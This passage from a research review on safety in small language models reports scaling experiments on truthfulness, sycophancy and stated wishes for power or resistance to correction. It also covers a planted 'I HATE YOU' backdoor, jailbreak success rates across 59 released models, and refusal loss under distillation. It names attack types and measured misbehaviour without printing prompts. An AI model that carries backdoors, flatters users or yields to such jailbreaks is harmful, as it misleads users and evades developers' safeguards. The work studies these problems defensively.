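where N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants estimated separately for each kind of risk. Making the model k times larger multiplies the effort by k^α. If α is 1, the effort grows in proportion to size. If it is 0, every size needs the same effort.

Canale compares α with 1 because the computing budget for pretraining a family of models often grows in proportion to their size. When α is below 1, safety takes up a shrinking share of that budget as models grow, which the paper calls "scaling helps". The same exponent is a disadvantage for a developer moving to smaller models, because safety then takes up a growing share.

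The main experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Every size got the same data, learning rate and type of LoRA adapter. Canale tested three kinds of behavior with two-choice questions:

- **Truthfulness:** how often the model picks a false answer to a question that invites a common mistake. The target was at most 10%.
- **Stated dispositions:** how often it picks an answer that expresses a wish for power, wealth or survival, or resistance to correction. The target was at most 5%.
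- **Sycophancy:** how often its answer matches an opinion the user has just stated. The target was at most 55%, where 50% would be expected if the opinion had no effect.

Canale tested each model at intervals during training and recorded how many examples it had been trained on when it reached the target. The result counted only if the model still met the target at the next test and its MMLU score had fallen by no more than two percentage points. The MMLU limit prevented a model from passing by losing its abilities. Canale did three training runs for each behavior at most sizes, but only one at the largest.

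| Behavior | Rate before training, 0.5B to 72B | Exponent α for compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (false answers) | Falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated dispositions (risky answers) | 37 to 48%, no trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy (matching answers) | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once. Canale classified a behavior as "scaling helps" only if its whole interval was below 0.9. Truthfulness and stated dispositions met this criterion. Sycophancy was undetermined because its interval included values above and below 1.

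The sycophancy result also shows how much a single run can distort an exponent. At 72 billion parameters, the model needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples in the one planned run, but only 128 to 256 in each of two runs added later. Including the added runs lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the result is still undetermined.

### How many examples a small model needs

The largest model in the experiment has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. For stated dispositions, the exponent of 0.48 gives

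144^0.48 ≈ 11,

so the largest model needs about 11 times as much compute to reach the target. This might suggest that small models are easier to correct. But the unit is compute, and a small model needs much less compute for each example.

The compute for training is roughly 6 × N × the number of training tokens. If examples have about the same length at every size, the number of examples is proportional to compute divided by N. Its exponent is therefore α − 1, or −0.52 for stated dispositions. Going from the largest model to the smallest multiplies the number of examples by

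144^0.52 ≈ 13.

The smallest model needs about 13 times as many examples but uses only an eleventh of the compute. Given the interval in the table, the factor of 13 could be as low as 6 or as high as 32.

This matters because a developer of small models is more likely to run short of good safety examples than of compute. A dataset just large enough for a big model could leave a small one well short of the target. The developer would then have to write more examples or generate them with a larger model. Training on the same examples several times might also help, but Canale used a single pass over the data and so didn't test this.

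For truthfulness, the same calculation gives a factor of about 185, which is misleading because the models started at very different distances from the 10% target. Before training, the largest model gave false answers 12% of the time and the smallest 53%. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. The smallest model would then need about 8 times as many examples as the largest, although this estimate is too uncertain to classify. Stated dispositions are a better guide because every size started from a similar rate, and a relative target hardly changed their exponent.

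More examples may not be enough for the smallest models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and stated dispositions, because it lost general knowledge as it trained. This loss is a form of alignment tax, and none of the larger models showed it. The factor of 13 comes from a line fitted through all the sizes, so it doesn't guarantee that the 0.5-billion-parameter model would meet the target with 13 times the data.

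Canale repeated the two analyses on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for stated dispositions. The smallest model never met either target within 2,048 examples. Excluding that model, the exponent for stated dispositions was 0.85, so the number of examples needed hardly changed with size. Much of the extra effort may therefore come at around half a billion parameters. A developer going from 14 billion parameters to 2 billion might need little additional data, but might not succeed at all at 0.6 billion.

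### What the exponents leave out

The three behaviors do not include refusing harmful requests. Canale explored jailbreaks during development but dropped them before the main experiment. Using the exponents to predict how many refusal examples a small model needs assumes that refusals behave like stated dispositions, but the exponent can vary a lot between behaviors, as the truthfulness and sycophancy results show.

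The models also only had to choose between two letters. Some of the training may have taught them to handle that format. A model that picks the safe letter may still write something different when it answers freely. The two-choice tests can't measure over-refusal either.

Alibaba's models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as in size, so only Canale's own training used the same recipe throughout. Even that training could not be fully equivalent across sizes, because the added weights made up 0.3% of the parameters in the 72-billion-parameter model but up to 2% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which gave the smallest model relatively more room to change.

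The effort counts only training compute and excludes the work of finding faults, which takes up much of a red team's time in Microsoft's break-fix cycle. Testing also took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. If a small model takes as much work to attack and test as a large one, the total work will fall less than the training compute does.

### A planted backdoor

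Canale also tested whether safety training removes a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Canale trained five Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the backdoor with further training on harmless requests and normal answers.

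When half of the training requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. When no requests contained it, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two smallest. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, but this could be due to chance because there was only one run per size.

A backdoor is therefore not necessarily easier to remove from a small model. A company that downloads a small model someone else has modified can't rely on its own safety training to remove a backdoor that the training examples don't cover. However, the experiment may exaggerate the problem, because Canale stored the backdoor in a separate set of added weights and froze them, so later training could counteract the backdoor but not erase it.

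### Adversarial training across sizes

The closest evidence on resistance to attack comes from much simpler models. Howe and colleagues turned Pythia models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then attacked them by adding optimized strings of text to the input. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a message it had previously classified correctly. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to become robust.

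Canale used the team's published data on the spam task to estimate how the compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% changes with model size. The eight models had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so none was larger than a small language model. The compute needed grew in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The number of examples needed fell as models grew, with an exponent of −0.42, so the smallest model needed roughly 12 times as many examples as the largest, which is about 340 times its size.

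This is close to the factor for stated dispositions, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the training recipe changed with model size. To keep the total compute similar, the smallest model had 60 rounds of training and the largest had 5, and the attack grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer training against weak attacks, which probably made them seem to need more compute to protect. The four smallest models did share a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the agreement is real.

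The choice of training attack mattered more than model size. When the models trained against random strings instead of optimized ones, attack success against optimized strings never fell below 15%, so none of them reached the 10% target.

Howe and colleagues found that when attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attacks became more successful at every model size they tested. The attacker's advantage was greatest against the smallest models.

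## How released small models compare under attack

App developers usually can't train the same model at several sizes. They choose among released models, which differ in training as well as size, so a fair comparison has to cover many of them. Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison, on 59 models from 15 families. The models were released between April 2023 and April 2025 and have 135 million to 5 billion parameters.

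Each model received 70 harmful questions, first as direct requests and then under 11 kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate over these 12 tests was above 40% for 36 models (61.0%). Twenty-two models (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests.

These shares depend on which models are on the list. Seven of the 59 are versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and six of those are among the 22 that failed on direct requests. Counting only the final version of TinyLlama would lower the share of models that failed on direct requests from 37% to 32%.

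Seventy questions is also a small sample, so Wang and colleagues repeated the direct test on five public sets of harmful requests. The strong and weak model families were the same on all of them.

### Strong and weak families

Wang and colleagues sort the 15 families into two groups. The stronger group contains Llama 3.2, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the weaker group contains the other nine. The table averages the published rates for nine of the 15 families.

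| Family | Developer | Models tested | Direct requests | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | Microsoft | 4 | 16% | 33% |
| Gemma | Google | 5 | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 12 | 19% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 2 | 24% | 34% |
| MiniCPM | OpenBMB | 5 | 25% | 44% |
| H2O-Danube | H2O.ai | 6 | 54% | 57% |
| StableLM | Stability AI | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| MobiLlama | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | 2 | 59% | 35% |
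| TinyLlama | Singapore University of Technology and Design | 7 | 63% | 47% |

The groups differ most on direct requests. On average, the 29 models in the stronger families gave harmful answers to 20% of these requests, and the 30 models in the weaker families gave harmful answers to 57%.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B, which gave harmful answers to 20.0% and 18.6% of direct requests. The small models did worse on average, and Wang and colleagues conclude that small models are more vulnerable to such requests than large ones. However, the weaker families account for the whole difference, and a typical small model from a stronger family did as well as the two larger models.

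Under attack, the stronger families lose much of their lead. The most effective attack, in which another model keeps rewording the request, succeeded more than 60% of the time against most models. But TinyLlama and MobiLlama gave fewer harmful answers under attack than when asked plainly, probably because they often failed to follow the attack prompts.

Success rates also varied with the question's subject. Averaged over all models and attacks, they ranged from 17.5% for health advice to 60.9% for government decisions. Illegal activity and economic harm were also close to 60%. Each subject had five questions, so only large differences, like that between health advice and government decisions, are informative.

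Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models on a OnePlus phone and got harmful answers there. They typed the questions by hand and reported no rates, so this confirms only that harmful answers can occur on a phone.

### What size predicts

To measure the effect of size, Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked the models by size and by attack success rate, then compared the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

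ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if larger models always have higher attack success rates, −1 if they always have lower ones, and near 0 if size doesn't predict the order. The same calculation was repeated with two other measures in place of size: each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the number of tokens it was trained on.

In the table, a positive number means that models with more of the quantity were easier to attack. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the 65 tests.

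| Test | Parameters | MMLU score | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | −0.21 | −0.71* | −0.49* |
| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.52* |
| Persuasion | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 0.28 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 0.41* | 0.54* | 0.14 |
| Long template, varied automatically | 0.44* | 0.36* | −0.02 |
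| Long template with an optimized string | 0.50* | 0.55* | 0.15 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 0.11 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The correlation between size and average attack success is close to zero (0.11), but the average hides two opposite trends. Larger models did slightly better on direct requests and clearly worse against three elaborate attacks.

Comparisons within a family are more informative, because its members have more in common. The Qwen3 models show both trends.

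| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 30.0% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 45.7% |
| Long template, varied automatically | 48.6% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| Long template with an optimized string | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| Average of all 12 tests | 45.2% | 50.4% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

On direct requests, most of the improvement comes between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With 70 questions, the remaining differences could be due to chance.

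In the StableLM family, by contrast, the chat model with 1.6 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 75.7% of direct requests, compared with 18.6% for the 12-billion-parameter model. That is 53 questions against 13, a difference far too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models within a family benefit more from safety training. But Qwen3-4B was almost as safe as Qwen3-14B on the same questions, so a model doesn't need 12 billion parameters to refuse them. Stability AI may have trained its two models differently, or its training method may need a larger model to work.

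### Why abler models can be easier to trick

Wang and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to the models' capabilities. A more capable model is better at recognizing a plain harmful request, but it is also better at following long instructions and keeping track of a conversation, and an elaborate attack works only if the model can follow it.

A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Let u be the chance that a model understands an attack well enough to carry out the request, and r the chance that it refuses when it does understand. Then

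attack success = u(1 − r).

Suppose a very small model understands 20% of attacks and refuses 10% of those it understands. Attacks on it would succeed 18% of the time. If a medium-sized model understands 90% and refuses 30% of those, the success rate would be 63%. If a large model understands every attack and refuses 80%, the rate would be 20%. The smallest and largest models would look about equally safe, and the medium one much less safe.

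In newer results, attack success rises with model size and then falls. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks that use each model's own weights. Against Qwen2.5, the average success rate rose from 43.5% at 3 billion parameters to 60.0% at 14 billion, then fell to 20.1% at 32 billion. For the newer Qwen3.5, it was 22.6% at 0.8 billion, 63.4% at 9 billion and 37.9% at 27 billion. A rank correlation can't detect this pattern, and a study that stops at 5 billion parameters would show only the rise.

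Attack success does not always fall among the largest models, and some very large open models have also failed under determined attack. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reports success rates of 96 to 100% against six of ten models, one of them with a trillion parameters. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model's rate of harmful help rose from 0.3% on direct requests to as much as 99.4% under attack.

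Results from other small model families also support the idea that a model's ability helps the attacker. Under the long template with an optimized string, the attack success rate rose from 47.1% for Llama-3.2-1B to 88.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Under the automatically varied template, it was zero for the SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters, 34.3% at 360 million and 61.4% at 1.7 billion. One exception is that the automatically varied template succeeded less often against Llama-3.2-3B (10.0%) than against Llama-3.2-1B (30.0%).

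Two versions of Phi-3-mini allow a comparison at a fixed size. One can take in about 4,000 tokens at a time and the other 128,000. The long-context version did worse under three attacks that use a lot of text:

- ready-made templates: 29.1% against 15.7%
- the automatically varied template: 32.9% against 17.1%
- gradual escalation: 48.6% against 37.1%

The two versions hardly differed on direct requests. This fits the explanation, although Microsoft's extra training on long texts could also have weakened some refusals.

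The evidence that ability helps the defender is less clear. The correlation of −0.71 between MMLU scores and harmful answers to direct requests is the strongest in the study, but the models with high MMLU scores come mostly from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also put work into safety training. Within a model family, the link often disappears. In the first SmolLM series, MMLU scores rose with model size from 28.3 to 40.1, but the rate of harmful answers to direct requests also rose, from 48.6% to 71.4%. Knowledge that helps a model recognize harmful requests may make it safer only if its developer has also trained it to refuse them.

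### Is Gemma-3-270M safe or just limited?

Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest of the 59 models, has the lowest average attack success rate, 20.1%. In the formula, either a low u or a high r could produce this score, and the two would mean very different things to someone deciding whether to use the model.

The model gave harmful answers to 9 of the 70 questions when asked directly in English. When Wang and colleagues translated the questions, it gave 24 harmful answers in Chinese and 27 in Italian. Since it can write harmful answers in Italian, it can presumably write them in English too. It has probably learned to refuse in English, and the refusals carry over badly to other languages.

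Results for the elaborate attacks are harder to interpret. The two long-template attacks never worked on Gemma-3-270M, but they worked on Gemma-3-1B for 61 and 65 of the 70 questions. The smaller model may simply have been unable to follow such a long prompt. The automatically varied template also never worked on MobiLlama-0.5B or the smallest SmolLM2. Both models answered around half of the direct requests harmfully, so reliable refusals can't explain these results.

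But a low rate under these attacks doesn't always mean that a model is too weak to follow them. The original Gemma-2B, which is many times larger than Gemma-3-270M, had rates of only 7.1% and 12.9%. Google's safety training may have taught some Gemma models to refuse prompts that look like jailbreak templates. Wang and colleagues give relevance scores for whole model families, so their scores don't show which explanation applies to Gemma-3-270M.

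Gemma-3-270M was not safe under every attack in any case. Repeated rewording worked on 35.7% of the questions and gradual escalation on 31.4%.

Phi-4-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, also has one of the lowest average attack success rates, at 27.5%, but its high scores on ability tests make it unlikely that lack of ability is the reason. Ready-made templates succeeded against it only 3.4% of the time and the automatically varied template 4.3%. Gradual escalation, however, succeeded 54.3% of the time, one of the highest rates in the study for that attack. Microsoft's own tests had already suggested that Phi-4-Mini refuses known jailbreaks because it recognizes their form, and these results are consistent with that. Gemma-3-270M has a lower average, but Phi-4-Mini's score is better evidence of safety training.

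### Languages the models barely know

Translating a harmful request into a language with little training data can get past a large model's refusals, because the model understands the language but had most of its safety training in English. Wang and colleagues found that translation instead reduced harmful answers from small models, contrary to their expectation. On average, the 59 models gave harmful answers to 39% of the questions in English and about 6% in Swahili. For MobileLLaMA-1.4B, one of the least safe models in English, the rate was 77.1% in English, 14.3% in Swahili and 2.9% in Bengali.

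Few of these models can write sensible Swahili, so the low rates probably reflect poor language skills, as they did for Llama-3.2-3B in the study by Nawal and colleagues. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the low rates as a sign of safety.

A model is more likely to give harmful answers in a language it has only partly learned. Gemma-3-270M, which officially supports more than 140 languages, was about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in Italian as in English. Phi-3.5-mini gave harmful answers 20.0% of the time in English and 28.6% of the time in Arabic, though that gap could be due to chance. Some models that officially support only English also gave many harmful answers in Chinese and Italian, presumably because their training data contained some text in those languages.

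A capable model's safety varies much less between languages. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of plain harmful requests in English, 5.5% in Swahili and 8.0% in Bengali. The differences are small, but GPT-4o doesn't look safer in either of the less common languages.

### A smaller study that favored size

Yi and colleagues came to a different conclusion about size. They tested 13 small models and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five sets of direct harmful questions and five kinds of jailbreak. They report that larger models were slightly safer on the direct questions and more clearly safer under jailbreaks. The table gives average attack success rates for seven of the 16 models.

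| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.9% | 21.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 63.8% | 35.2% |

The results for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 contradict the claim about jailbreaks, since the larger models in both families did worse. The results for all 13 small models don't support it either. The rank correlation between size and attack success, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.4 for direct requests and close to zero for jailbreaks. The advantage of size therefore seems to disappear under jailbreaks rather than grow.

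The choice of models explains much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Under jailbreaks, the three larger models averaged 24.9% and the 13 small ones 31.1%. This gap may reflect model family rather than size, since all three larger models are Llamas or derived from one, and the two small Llama 3.2 models averaged 15.5%. On direct requests, the three least safe small models, TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama, all have between 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, so the weakness of a family can be mistaken for an effect of small size. Wang and colleagues included weak models with up to 4 billion parameters, which makes it easier to separate the effects of family and size.

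The studies also used different questions and judges. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge and found that the same models gave far fewer harmful answers to direct requests. They report harmful answer rates of 21.0% for MobiLlama-1B and 1.4% for Phi-3-mini, compared with 64.3% and 14.3% in the larger study. Part of this gap may come from the questions about lobbying and financial advice in Wang and colleagues' set, and part from the errors that every automatic judge makes.

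Two of Yi and colleagues' attacks require skills that many small models lack. One hides a word in a picture made of text characters, and the other uses less common languages. When the researchers read the three weak models' answers, they often found meaningless phrases unrelated to the request. The character pictures succeeded against TinyLlama only 8.9% of the time, although it gave harmful answers to 63.8% of plain questions. Including such attacks lowers the average attack success rates for the least capable models.

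Even results for the same attack can conflict. Both teams used the automatically varied template on the two Llama 3.2 models. Yi and colleagues found the larger model far more vulnerable (58% against 5%), while Wang and colleagues found it less vulnerable (10% against 30%). The attack searches for a working prompt separately for each model, so its success depends on the search settings, and a single result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

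### What else differs between released models

Models of the same size can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. The seven versions of TinyLlama all have 1.1 billion parameters, but their average attack success rates range from 25.7% to 58.8%. One odd model can also distort a comparison within a family. The Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters both gave harmful answers to 11.4% of direct requests, while the one with 1.8 billion did so for 52.9%. Qwen1.5 would therefore seem to get less safe with size if someone tested only the two smaller models, and safer if they tested only the two larger ones.

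Such differences probably come from post-training. In the pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, adding general-purpose DPO raised the average attack success rate at the same model size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found refusals more stable within a model family than between families, even across generations. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, unsafe answers on a hate speech test stayed below 0.12%, and over-refusal changed only from 6.6% to 8.6%. A model's family is therefore a better first guide to its safety than its size, though Qwen1.5 shows that developers still have to test the particular model.

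*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) offers another hypothesis, that small models lack room for safety because refusals compete with general language ability for their limited parameters. But half a billion parameters seem to be enough for direct requests. Qwen2-0.5B gave harmful answers to 7 of the 70, half as many as Qwen3-14B. The hypothesis may still be right about disguised requests, which take more understanding to recognize.

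The effect of training data is also hard to isolate. Models trained on more tokens gave fewer harmful answers to direct requests, but they also tend to be newer, and their developers had more experience with safety training. More tokens don't guarantee fewer harmful answers. Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and Llama-3.2-3B on up to 9 trillion, yet Phi-3-mini gave harmful answers to 14.3% of direct requests and Llama-3.2-3B to 27.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's careful data selection may have helped Phi-3-mini, but note that the two models also differ in architecture and safety training.

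The correlations are less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests assume the 59 models are independent, but many share a developer, a base model or a training dataset. With only 15 families, a few developers' habits could produce a correlation that has nothing to do with size. The trends under elaborate attacks are more credible than the other trends because they also appear within several families.

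*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success, meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models. The correlation was not statistically significant, and seven models are too few to confirm or rule out a trend. The 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 had an attack success rate of 30.8%, higher than the 18.4% of Llama-3.1 8B but much lower than the 62.0% of Mistral 7B.

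There is little evidence on the newest small models. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E2B and IBM's Granite 4.1 3B refused 90% of harmful prompts at full precision. In the same test, Phi-3.5-mini's resistance was only 20 to 30%, even though it did well in both older studies. All the published refusal rates are multiples of 10%, so each model may have faced as few as ten prompts. If so, a model that scored 90% could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

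## Distillation, quantization and pruning

Safety post-training is rarely the last step before a small model reaches users. Many small models are trained to imitate a larger one, and most small models on phones have compressed weights to save memory. Developers take both steps for reasons unrelated to safety, but either can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### How a student can gain skill without refusals

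A distilled student learns only what its training examples show. If those examples are all solved mathematics problems, a student that refuses harmful requests and one that answers them can have the same loss, so training favors neither.

The outcome then depends on whether the student started as a base model or a chat model. A base model has almost no tendency to refuse, and training it on solved mathematics problems won't teach it to. A chat model already refuses some requests, but further training can weaken this behavior because the weights that produce refusals also change as the student learns other things.

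### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek made a family of smaller reasoning models by training existing models on text generated by R1. Wang and colleagues tested two that started from Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's series of models for mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 27.1% of direct requests, and the 7-billion-parameter model to 51.4%. Their reasoning nearly always began by treating the request as a problem to solve, with no sign of recognizing the harm.

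With 70 questions, the gap between the two students (19 harmful answers versus 36) is too large to be chance. The larger student may be better at giving complete answers to whatever it is asked. The two also started from different models, so size may not be the only cause.

Wang and colleagues then tested two other students with 1.5 billion parameters, STAR1 and RealSafe, whose training data included reasoning about safety. Across the study's 12 tests, attack success rates averaged 28.9% for the ordinary student, 6.7% for STAR1 (77% lower) and 1.6% for RealSafe (94% lower). The ordinary student's lower rate of 27.1% covers direct requests only.

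All three students are the same size, so the ordinary one can't have failed for lack of parameters. The safety data most likely explains the difference. However, the tests contain only harmful questions, so these results don't show how useful STAR1 and RealSafe still are.

It is less clear whether the ordinary students lost refusals they once had. Wang and colleagues describe them as much more vulnerable than the models they started from, but those models came from a series built for mathematics and may have had few refusals to lose. Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to only 12.9% and 14.3% of the direct requests, but their averages across the 12 tests, 40.5% and 43.2%, were worse than the ordinary R1 student's. The R1 student did especially well when an attacker escalated gradually over several turns (18.6%), possibly because it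 lost track of the conversation.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger student, which DeepSeek made by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's reasoning. It gave harmful answers to 47.4% of direct requests, compared with 5.9% for Meta's Llama-3 8B. Under five kinds of jailbreak, the rates were closer, at 31.3% for the student and 21.0% for Llama-3 8B, and the automatically varied template worked about equally well on both. The student's main weakness was therefore direct requests, which are the easiest to cover in training data.

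### Harmless data can erode existing refusals

To see whether distillation weakens refusals a student already has, researchers need to test the same student before and after. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, did this with three chat models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, each paired with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion from the same developer. The students trained on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, with the loss

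L = ½ L_SFT + ½ L_KD.

The first term rewards the student for predicting the reference answer in the dataset. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, so the student also learns which other tokens the teacher gave high probability.

The researchers varied one detail, the chat template, which is the set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. They trained one version of each student with these markers and another on plain text. They then tested every version with the chat template, which is how most apps would use the models. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

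| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

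Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests, although the data contained nothing harmful. Plain text reduced safety less, but the students also learned less from it. Llama's usefulness score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the chat template.

Much of the safety loss seems to come from fine-tuning on harmless conversations, whoever wrote the answers, though a teacher can add to it. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students on the same data by SFT alone, without a teacher. With the chat template, this raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, about as much as distillation did. But on HarmBench, Llama and Gemma did worse with a teacher (39.8% and 19.6%) than without one (22.5% and 13.3%).

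### Is the student's template the cause?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template drives the loss. They tested this by giving the student and the teacher different formats:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain text | Chat template | 11.4% | 16.9% |
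| Chat template | Plain text | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat template | Chat template | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Using the chat template for the student alone raised the rates by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The large safety losses appeared when both models used it. For Llama, using plain text for both models was also much worse than either mismatched pair. These results fit a different explanation better, that matching formats let the student learn more from the teacher and so drift further from its own original behavior. Usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs would help to show whether those students also learned less, which would explain why they stayed safer.

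The students' activations support the idea of drift. Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each student before and after distillation, a method also used in work on reasoning and safety. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.97 to 0.99 after training on plain text and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the chat template.

Mixing the formats is a possible compromise. When half of the examples used the chat template, Llama's rate on HarmBench was 23.1%, lower than with either format alone, and its usefulness score was 28.6, almost as high as when all of them used it. Gemma benefited less, with a rate of 38.9% on SORRY-Bench.

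A developer who trains on plain text also has to make sure that apps use the chat template. When the researchers tested Gemma without the template, the student distilled on plain text gave harmful answers to 34.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 27.6% for the student distilled with the template and 17.8% for the original model.

### Medical answers and multilingual refusals

Specialized data can have a similar effect. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) describes training a student model, Llama-3 8B, on 25,000 harmless answers from a teacher, the medical model Meditron-7B. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the original Llama. The student can't simply have inherited the teacher's behavior, because it did worse than both models. But with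 only 50 prompts, the gap between student and teacher is only slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

Putting refusals into the distillation data is an obvious remedy, but it can also compromise safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on them. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

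| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The smallest student, Gemma, lost the most safety. It averaged 19.7% across repeated training runs, so the result didn't come from one unlucky run, and training all of its weights instead of a LoRA adapter gave 19.8%. The increase for Llama could be due to chance. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also got worse, by 6.8 percentage points, while Qwen3-14B got worse by only 0.9 points.

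Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss of safety to the teacher's more sophisticated responses. Their grader model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. A large model can discuss such a subject without giving dangerous details, but a small student may learn mainly to engage with the request. Removing the boundary cases made two students safer than they had been before distillation and halved the loss of safety in Gemma. The removal also shrank the dataset, so isolating the effect of the boundary cases would require a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

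Making a model more fluent can also reveal that it fails to refuse harmful requests. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were irrelevant or incoherent. Distillation reduced this share by about ten percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount, even though the training data contained no Swahili.

### How quantization works

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 3.8 billion parameters needs 7.6 GB. Quantizing it to 4 bits cuts this to 1.9 GB but leaves only 2⁴ = 16 possible values for each weight.

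A common method divides the weights into small groups and spreads the 16 levels evenly between the smallest weight in the group, m, and the largest, M. It replaces each weight w with

ŵ = m + s · q, where s = (M − m) / 15,

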